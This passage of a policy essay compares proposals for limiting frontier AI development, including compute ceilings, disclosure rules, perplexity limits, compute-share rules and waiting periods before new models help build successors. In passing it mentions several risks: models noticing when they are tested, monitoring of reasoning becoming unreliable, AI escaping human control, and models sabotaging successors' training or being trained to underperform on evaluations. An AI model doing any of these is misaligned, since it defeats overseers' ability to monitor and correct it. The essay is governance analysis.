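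The plan takes advantage of how few companies can make advanced chips. *The Closing Window* also judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Governments would have to find and register the older chips, check that nobody was training on them, and phase them out as replacements arrived. Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them.

Whether that is enough depends on the size of the run a government wants to prevent. Suppose the world had chips equivalent to 20 million H100s and 0.1% stayed hidden. If one organisation ran all 20,000 of those together, it would need about four years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only about 35 hours to reach 10^24. MIRI argues more generally in its draft that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

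Defenders of the hardwired pause are mostly thinking of runs at least as large as Astra's. William Fithian, another co-author, told Nautilus that Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to disguise as other work. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede in Mint that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect, and that hiding a run will get easier as training becomes more efficient. So although the researchers call their plan a pause, it could most reliably prevent growth beyond the current frontier, which is also the purpose of a high ceiling.

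The plan assumes that the US and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has. Fithian says the tools for verification are still in development. Eichengreen and his co-authors say the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. They also suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use the older chips for work they declare openly. Outsiders could see a good deal of that work, though it is unclear from the sources how much training it could include.

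### The Sanders and Casar bill

In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban that doesn't depend on the size of a training run. Sanders's Senate office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

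*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first, which is close to MIRI's, is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The second is much broader than what most people mean by superintelligence, and a court might find that some current models already meet it.

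The summary gives no FLOP threshold and doesn't say what counts as "advanced" development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the sponsors had not yet released the full text and that support for the ban was unclear. MIRI chose FLOP because nobody can be sure what a model can do until after training it, which is also a problem for a ban based on capability. The temporary pause could address that problem, but companies would need to know which runs to stop, and a compute limit is one obvious way to specify them.

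The bill would provide more visibility into frontier development than a limit on compute would. The new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage from development to use, and supervise the removal of any it found. It could do this monitoring without the permanent ban.

AI Futures Project offers a simpler way to define a temporary halt. Companies would have to use all of their compute to run models for outside customers, with none left for training. An inspector would then only have to check whether a company was training at all, without adding up FLOP. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume.

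Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams reported on 30 November 2026 that he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can make it safely if they slow down. Casar replied that slowing down is not enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project object more specifically to Amodei's proposals for testing and approving individual models. They argue that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will turn out to be, so companies might continue as before with official approval. The same objection applies to a high ceiling that companies may exceed once they have shown that a model is safe.

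### A lower ceiling needs closer monitoring

These researchers think each reduction in the ceiling adds a margin of safety. *AI breakout time* argues that existing models speed up the development of their successors, so a country or company that broke a pause would progress faster if it started with more capable models. A lower ceiling would therefore give others more time to notice and respond. Existing models weaken this argument, because a rule-breaker could use GPT-6 Astra for help no matter where governments set the limit for new runs.

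A lower ceiling also affects more developers. Outside estimates put no run above 10^27 FLOP so far, but by mid-2025 there were 33 known models above 10^25 and at least 50 above 10^24. One reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds, who hoped the proposal would succeed, warned that it might meet resistance because its ceiling is so far below the EU's threshold and California's 10^26 FLOP threshold. A lower ceiling also makes illegal runs harder to find, because the number of chips a developer needs to exceed it falls in proportion. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and compares the results with the judgements in MIRI's draft.

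| Ceiling, in FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | How hard it is to find that many chips in one place, on MIRI's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | about 290,000 | Easy |
| 10^26 | about 29,000 | Probably relatively easy |
| 10^25 | about 2,900 | Between relatively easy (10,000 chips) and unclear (1,000) |
| 10^24 | about 290 | Between unclear (1,000 chips) and quite difficult (under 100) |

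MIRI admits that probably nobody can reliably monitor its limit of 16 chips, and says it gave ease of monitoring little weight. Another reader of MIRI's post thought what governments can enforce should be a central consideration. An H100 could perform 10^20 FLOP in about 27 hours. If that were enough for superintelligence, a limit that low would be very impractical to enforce, so in this reader's view a plan should not depend on one. *Is a pause enforceable*, which introduces Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to control.

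Arms control offers a precedent for limiting only what can be detected. MIRI's draft notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. This precedent supports a high ceiling only if the training runs that escape detection are fairly harmless, which MIRI doubts.

In its draft, MIRI proposes to address the problem of small runs by monitoring people as well as chips. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence to check that nobody was developing better training methods. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It concedes that a government could misuse these powers, but considers this less dangerous than leaving perhaps one to ten individuals in control of a superintelligence.

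Officials would learn more about each permitted run under MIRI's draft than under a high ceiling, since they would see the code and data before training began. Most of this information would stay with the technical body and the US and Chinese governments. The permitted runs would also be much smaller, because frontier developers could no longer lawfully train the models that a high ceiling is supposed to make visible.

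## The case for disclosure without a ceiling

Supporters of disclosure would let developers train models of any size, as long as they told governments or the public much more about their work. They disagree about whether this requirement should apply to anyone who trains a large enough model or to any company that spends enough on AI. Some critics oppose every new limit because they expect it to benefit the biggest AI companies.

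### Training compute as a filter

A regulator can learn the size of a training run before the run begins, which is one of the main reasons Heim and Koessler give for using this measure. Afterwards, the company that supplied the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model or its training data. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill customers, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. A developer also can't reduce the total much without getting a worse model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the test the law uses.

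A compute threshold also picks out the richest developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. At the same price, 10^27 FLOP would cost $700 million, which hardly any university or startup could pay. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller developers. Better training methods let smaller runs produce more capable models, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also let many more developers train capable models, which is a reason to raise it if regulators can't supervise them all.

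Heim and Koessler are reluctant to let compute determine what a developer may do because it predicts harm only indirectly. Training compute predicts how well a model guesses text, which predicts what the model can do, which predicts how much harm it might cause. None of these predictions is exact, and the harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that duties based on such a crude measure should be light and that a regulator should be able to lift them later.

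The EU AI Act lets the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and so avoid the extra duties. Under a ceiling, the developer could only predict what the model would be able to do if trained, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

Compute thresholds have been compared to screening rules in other fields, which use an easily measured number to decide what gets a closer look. The US Environmental Protection Agency studies the ecological risk of a contaminant thoroughly only if its concentration exceeds a certain level. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they pose to society.

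One passage in their paper is more favourable to a high ceiling. They say their reservations may not apply when a threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would be that high. However, their example of an acceptable requirement is that large cloud providers check their customers' identities, which is far milder than forbidding a model. Their reasoning supports setting any ceiling high, but it doesn't show that a country should have one.

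*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, "rather than an end in and of itself". It does mention that a law with several tiers could include a level above which nobody may train, with exceptions such as an international safety consortium. It warns that companies may count compute creatively to stay below a threshold, and suggests that regulators monitor somewhat smaller runs to catch them.

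Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay, describes how such a filter would work. Regulators would set a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need. Developers would test every model above it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and regulators would restrict only the models that failed. If no model at that level turned out to be dangerous, regulators would raise the threshold.

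Critics had suggested dropping compute thresholds and measuring danger directly. According to the essay, somebody would still have to decide which models to test. Testing all of them would be so expensive that many startups would close, and the largest companies would gain even more of the market.

This plan relied on each generation of models being larger than the last. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a threshold set just below GPT-5's expected size might have missed it. The essay partly anticipated this problem, since OpenAI had just released a model that improved by other means. The essay suggested also counting reinforcement learning or inference compute, or including any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The last option would require regulators to test a model to find out whether they had to test it, and the essay calls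 it "a bit of a fudge".

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to large AI companies, whatever the size of their models. Ball was a policy researcher who later joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample rule applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and say a legislature could count only spending on compute. Ball uses much the same definition of frontier AI research in a draft transparency law.

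Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, so it performed better with more inference compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

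They also doubt that regulators could agree on how to count training compute:

- If one model writes training data for another, does the compute used to write it count?
- If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the lost work count?
- If a model keeps learning while people use it, is all of that use training?
- If a large model discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train a small model, should the law treat the small model as large?

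Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that each of these questions has many possible answers and that different American states will choose different ones. Companies near the threshold would then look for a way of counting that keeps them under it, and regulators would spend their time auditing the count without making anyone safer.

Uncertainty about which compute counts toward a training run is a bigger problem for a ceiling than for a reporting threshold. Suppose a developer's final run takes 9 × 10^26 FLOP, after a failed attempt that used 2 × 10^26. Under a reporting threshold of 10^26, the developer has to report whether or not the failed attempt counts. Under a ceiling of 10^27, the run is legal only if the failed attempt doesn't count. A threshold based on spending is also less sensitive to such choices, since a company that spends $5 billion a year is far above $1 billion under any reasonable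 accounting.

Some dangers also have little to do with the size of any one model. A company might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, quietly abolish its own safety checks, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the business. By contrast, what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory usually doesn't make that pill riskier. American law therefore tends to regulate banks as companies and drugs as products.

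Under their approach, a company might have to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and on how it had looked for them. It might also have to report big decisions between those reports, such as starting a new form of training. The law wouldn't need to define a "new model", which is hard to do when developers constantly adjust old ones. The rules could also be stricter, up to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants undergo. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, though they consider some disclosure requirements justified.

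Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious with only five to ten frontier developers in the US. The second, more serious objection is that a rule for big spenders will miss dangerous capabilities if they spread to cheap models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good solution to this, and recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

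A compute ceiling has the same weakness, so the weakness is not a reason to prefer a ceiling. At Heim and Koessler's price, a company that trained at 10^27 FLOP would spend $700 million on chips for the final run, before paying for staff and experiments, so it would almost certainly meet the $1 billion test. The spending rule would therefore cover the companies that a high ceiling affects, as well as a company that spent the same money on many smaller runs.

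A third possibility is to define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a government body develop such a definition with the private sector and keep it up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law covers a model only once a dangerous capability is found, developers will have a reason not to look for one. Spending and planned compute are more practical starting points because companies can't avoid knowing both in advance.

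### What the Institute for Progress would disclose

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help create the tools to "pace" automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems taking over AI research. In August the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, responded with 23 recommendations. It found the evidence on the effects of automation unclear. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. More disclosure could help explain the difference.

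The institute wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers. It would also like to know how far ahead their internal models are of their public ones, and how often a person checks the work that companies delegate to AI. But it doesn't want the law to require any of this. It supports narrower laws that would require companies to publish how they manage risk and how they intend their models to behave, and to report serious incidents to the government. These laws would also protect whistleblowers.

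The institute would therefore let companies choose whether to disclose some figures, including the compute figures that a government would need to enforce a ceiling. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the existing evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Voluntary reports can be detailed. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August, its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI says it will continue such reports even if no law requires them, while protecting proprietary information. But OpenAI decides which numbers to publish, and usage figures don't show how much faster the research is going.

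Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes requiring companies to report on the automation of AI research every quarter and whenever something important changes. Government examiners and accredited private auditors would check the companies' safety practices. The reports would be confidential, and the public would get only an annual summary that combines them.

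Disclosure also requires people who can understand the reports. The Institute for Progress proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff inside frontier developers. The $84 million is about an eighth of what the chips for a single run of 10^27 FLOP would cost at Heim and Koessler's price.

### Five tests for a ceiling

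The institute chose its recommendations with five tests, which Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set out for a wider audience. The tests are meant to find policies that a government wouldn't regret if the danger turned out to be small. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP does well on some of them and badly on others:

1. **It should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.** A ceiling does this poorly. It would forbid a harmless weather model that needed 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but allow an AI system to run a thousand experiments of 10^24 FLOP each in search of a better way to train AI.
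2. **It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.** This is where a high ceiling does best. People could keep using every current model, and developers could use the chips they no longer needed for huge runs to serve more customers.
3. **It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves harmless.** A ceiling well above the largest run costs little until developers reach it, and then the cost is whatever larger models would have achieved. With Astra already close to 10^27, a ceiling at that level would bind almost immediately.
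4. **It should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.** Within one country a ceiling is fairer than voluntary restraint, because a reckless company can't get ahead by training a larger model. A country that adopted one alone would hold back only its own developers.
5. **It should not create a regulator that is likely to misuse its power.** A fixed number leaves officials little discretion. They gain much more if they can grant exemptions, change the number or switch off chips remotely, as most of the detailed proposals would allow.

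Disclosure does better on the third test, because information about AI research is useful however large the risk turns out to be. It also does better on the fifth, since an official who can only read reports can't stop a company's work. If automated research crossed a danger threshold agreed in advance, the institute would go further and encourage companies to move staff and compute to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. This threshold would depend on what the AI was doing, not on the size of a company's training runs.

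### The case against any limit

Opponents of any limit suspect the motives of companies that ask for one. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative in October 2026, is about Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" through regulation and cooperation between companies. Amodei wants permanent embedded evaluators and a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety. He doesn't propose a limit on the size of training runs, but much of the article's argument would apply to one.

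The magazine argues that established companies could afford to comply with the rules but new ones couldn't. It also points out that frontier developers lose money because each has to keep spending on training to keep up with the others. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, but its costs rose faster. If everyone had to slow down, the leaders could spend less without fearing that a more ambitious rival would overtake them.

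Two historical parallels support this. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help. His ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration, which let industries coordinate in ways that antitrust law normally forbids. Before that, railway companies lobbied for a law that made them publish their rates. Secret discounts had undermined their agreements to keep prices up, and published rates let each company see whether the others were cheating.

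The railway example counts against disclosure as much as against ceilings. If companies publish how they use their compute, their competitors will also read it, and could use it to check that nobody is breaking an agreement to slow down. Confidential reports to a regulator would prevent that, but the public would learn much less.

A high ceiling partly fits the cartel theory, because it limits the most expensive part of the competition and the government would catch the cheats. A challenger with more money than the leaders couldn't overtake them by training a larger model. But a ceiling would also help smaller rivals catch up. A company whose largest run is 2 × 10^26 FLOP could reach 10^27 in a year if it kept up the industry's usual growth, and the leaders couldn't lawfully move further ahead in size, though they would still have better methods, more data and more customers. A ceiling also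 wouldn't limit how many customers a company serves or how little it charges them, so it would be a poor way to keep prices high. Licences and exemptions would protect the leaders better, because large companies have more money and lawyers to obtain them.

The magazine relies mainly on motives and historical parallels. It gives no example of an AI company that safety rules have driven out of business. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might all support slowing down to save money, but they might also do so because they are worried about the same danger.

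A simpler objection is that a ceiling would delay the benefits of better AI. Fist and Khan call slowing the frontier "a drastic step", since better AI might lead to new cures and abundant robotic labor. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can say how many cures would have come from a model that was never trained. But Fist and Khan also think a temporary limit on automated research needn't slow innovation overall, if the people and chips went to applied tools like AlphaFold instead. The same could happen under a high ceiling. How much society would lose depends on how much more a model trained with over 10^27 FLOP could do than the best model trained with less.

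The remaining worry is about the officials who would enforce a limit. Officials who can refuse permission for a training run could refuse it to a company whose owner had annoyed the government, or grant it to one whose products the army needs. The American Conservative predicts that governments will protect their AI suppliers anyway as they come to rely on them for military work. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are open to strict oversight of large companies, think that rules on who may possess or use powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty. They also expect regulators to be short of technical expertise for years.

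### Reading the reports takes time

A defender of ceilings could accept much of this and still object that a developer can keep training larger models while regulators read its reports. Fist and colleagues say that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. Suppose a developer files a report every three months, and the government needs another six months to study it and agree on a response. A development from the start of the reporting period would be nine months old by the time the government agreed, and at that rate the capabilities would have grown about three and a half times.

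The Institute for Progress warns that automated research could speed up AI progress "quickly and with limited warning", and asks how long policymakers would really have to decide. It wants a government body to work out danger thresholds and responses in advance, but it doesn't recommend that governments or companies commit to them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would only begin to consider what to do.

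With a ceiling, the legislature would already have made that decision. A developer that had trained a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP couldn't start a run of 5 × 10^27 while officials were still studying that model. But officials would gain time only to the extent that progress came from larger runs.

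## The case for limiting something other than training compute

Some people who want limits on frontier development expect better methods and automated research to matter more than larger training runs from now on. A developer can pursue both without exceeding 10^27 FLOP, so these people would instead limit how well a model predicts text, how a company divides up its compute, how soon a new model may help build the next one, or how much risk a company creates.

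### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI posted on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people had reached a concrete milestone, agreed in advance, in understanding and monitoring AI systems. Later limits would work the same way.

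Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and developers usually report its logarithm. They give the model text that it didn't see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N*

A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. The table converts Pachocki's figures into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, which are standard in machine learning.

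| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | Ability that Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | Recent OpenAI models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | An OpenAI model he doesn't name | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
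| 0.68 to 0.7 | about 50% | Future models | Unknown |

These small differences multiply over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence and that developers use the later stages mainly to draw it out. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to the model that scored 0.76, and important results suddenly began to come one after another. Pachocki fears that the same could happen in research on pretraining as soon as 2027. AI systems would then find ways to make their successors more intelligent faster than people could learn to monitor them.

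His example of a milestone is a replacement for today's main method of monitoring. Current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers check it for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking models to become less reliable, and models to get better at noticing when somebody is testing them.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. He expects the next set of surprising abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, so a limit slightly above 0.7 would fit his argument.

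Unlike a compute ceiling, a perplexity limit would account for better pretraining methods. Suppose a company learns to train the same model with a third of the compute. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, it could lawfully train a model that used to require 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Under a perplexity limit, it would have to stop at the same score, after a third of the computation. An employee of METR, an independent group that tests AI models, made this point in a personal capacity. He wasn't sure that perplexity was the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

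Developers can track perplexity throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run as it approached a perplexity limit. But perplexity would be harder for outsiders to confirm than total compute, because it doesn't appear in a data centre's records.

### What OpenAI's figures revealed

Outsiders have already learned something from OpenAI's graph that they could previously only guess. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noticed that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI had made most of its progress between the two models through later training stages and longer reasoning. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. The graph also includes an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2, so the public learned that OpenAI had something better than its released models.

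OpenAI attributes the rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation. But Pachocki says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. A regulator that knew only the size of each run could not have told how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from extra chips.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, soon published a score too, reporting 0.819 for the model MAI-2 Base, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set and both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

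Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their numbers as well. He thinks this would be useful even if nobody could compare the numbers between companies, because people could still follow each company's progress. But he suspects that Anthropic, which had just gone public, may be unable to publish before the restrictions on its communications end on 14 December. A newly public company also has to consider whether investors could sue over a number it left out of its prospectus.

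### Problems with perplexity as a limit

Most companies' scores are not comparable, because the companies use different test data and different tokenizers. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 bytes of text, which one tokenizer divides into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first model scores 0.8 nats per token, its total is 200 nats. The second model has the same total over fewer tokens, so it scores 1.0 and looks much worse. Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which would give both models about 0.29.

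That would fix the tokenizers but not the test data. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't inspect. Pachocki chose this data because OpenAI relies on it most, but he concedes that code is a poor test of older models such as GPT-2, given their training data. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

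A more basic problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better score than GPT-5.2, which came out later and was more capable, so a limit set between their scores would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2. A compute ceiling can do better here if the law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

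The score also has a floor somewhere above zero, since nobody could predict every token of a text. Pachocki doesn't know where the floor is, but he expects that as models approach it, ever smaller improvements in the score will correspond to ever larger improvements in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of the score would therefore permit bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence.

Companies normally try to score well on tests, but a limit would give them a reason to score badly. A company could leave most code out of pretraining, get a poor result on a test made of code, and then teach the model to program. An auditor could make this harder by choosing secret test data from many fields. This risk may be part of why Pachocki also wants other measurements, though he doesn't specify them.

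PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a further objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. This seems less serious for a limit meant to stop dangerously capable models, because a model can be dangerous and still make mistakes.

### Limits relative to human intelligence

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, gave the idea a broader purpose in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so they want to limit how much smarter than people AI systems can become. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

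Their second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They favour basing these thresholds on perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", together with other evaluations. For the first threshold, they want the test to be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Perplexity doesn't compare a model with people, though. A programmer's ability to guess the next token of OpenAI's code would reveal little about the programmer's intelligence. Somebody would still have to decide which score is too far above human intelligence, and Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of this. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman himself called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

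The proposal would cover frontier developers that accept a common standard. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and don't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. By their own account, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a cost to its business, without knowing whether its competitors were taking similar care, and the proposal leaves that problem unsolved. A shared limit would help only if the companies could see each other's scores and trust them.

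### A limit on how a company uses its chips

AI Futures Project would regulate what companies do with their compute, however large or capable their models are. One option it published in August 2026 would require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% would have to cover all work on making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

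Consider a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, each delivering 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Its 5% would be 50,000 H100s, which would need about 19 months to reach 10^27 FLOP even if the company did no other research. With four million H100s, it would need less than five months. So the rule would limit training indirectly, but the limit would loosen as companies bought more chips. Unlike a ceiling, the rule would also restrict a company that ran a thousand small experiments instead of one enormous run.

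AI Futures Project expects companies to look for ways to do research through the services they sell to customers. A developer could sell access to another company, which would use the model to write training data and sell the data back. To prevent this, the group would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors working inside each company would check that claimed sales to customers were real.

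Much research makes AI both safer and more capable, and a regulator would struggle to separate the two. AI Futures Project would therefore let companies choose what research to do with the 25% share of compute but require them to publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the work and share the benefit with its competitors. Companies could also give the compute to nonprofit safety groups.

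Outsiders would learn more from this than from almost any register of training runs, because they could read the results of research that used a quarter of a leading company's chips. They would not see the company's most valuable methods, because it could get permission to withhold code that reveals the design of its models. The group recognises that very strict publication rules could make the research less useful, since companies would avoid using their best models and code in it. It suggests starting at about 5%, a share small enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raising the share once the rules worked.

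To estimate the effects, the group assumed that the shares would apply once AI could fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They also assumed that the published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would. In their model, the rule adds most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. They would prefer to have that time later, when AI is more dangerous but can also help more with safety research.

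For this reason the group wants the government to measure the capabilities of released and internal models, and adjust the shares accordingly. The group thinks that if a company trained its models to do badly on these tests, auditors could catch it by training the models further on similar tasks and having AI systems search the company's records for signs of cheating.

The rule would apply to "frontier AI companies", a term the group doesn't define. A test based on spending, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold, would fit the rule better than one based on the size of a training run, because the rule concerns the whole company.

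### A delay before new models can help build others

Anthropic and AI Futures Project have separately proposed slowing the use of AI in AI research. The best evidence for this approach comes from METR, which spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post highly critical of Anthropic, summarises METR's findings. METR estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. It also found the evidence from Anthropic's staff very hard to interpret. If the estimates are roughly right, a company could keep speeding up under a compute ceiling by using its models to improve its methods.

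*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November and written by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. Amodei wants the wait to give people time to study the new model.

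Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

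Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, thinks two weeks is absurdly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system. The waiting periods would then add at most 84 days in total, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

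AI Futures Project suggests a much stricter rule, under which companies could use a model to do or assist AI research only once at least nine months had passed since it finished training. Over Häggström's six generations, these waits could add up to four and a half years.

Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much the length of the wait matters. The company estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August 2026, under human supervision, but less than 1% in February. A nine-month rule in August would have limited its researchers to models trained by the previous November, which were probably leading very little of the work. A 14-day rule would have barely affected the researchers.

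AI Futures Project's model suggests that the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the project's minimum shares of compute while AI is weak, and slower progress once AI is strong. The rule would slow progress only slightly if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have less reason to oppose the rule. It would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage its successor's training.

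The longer delay could improve visibility too. Companies would have a reason to release models to the public before using them in their own research. Customers, independent researchers and regulators might then have months to discover a model's faults before the company used it to build anything. Today, a company can use a model internally for months without outsiders knowing it exists. Neither a ceiling nor a perplexity limit would change whether the company or the public gets to use a new model first.

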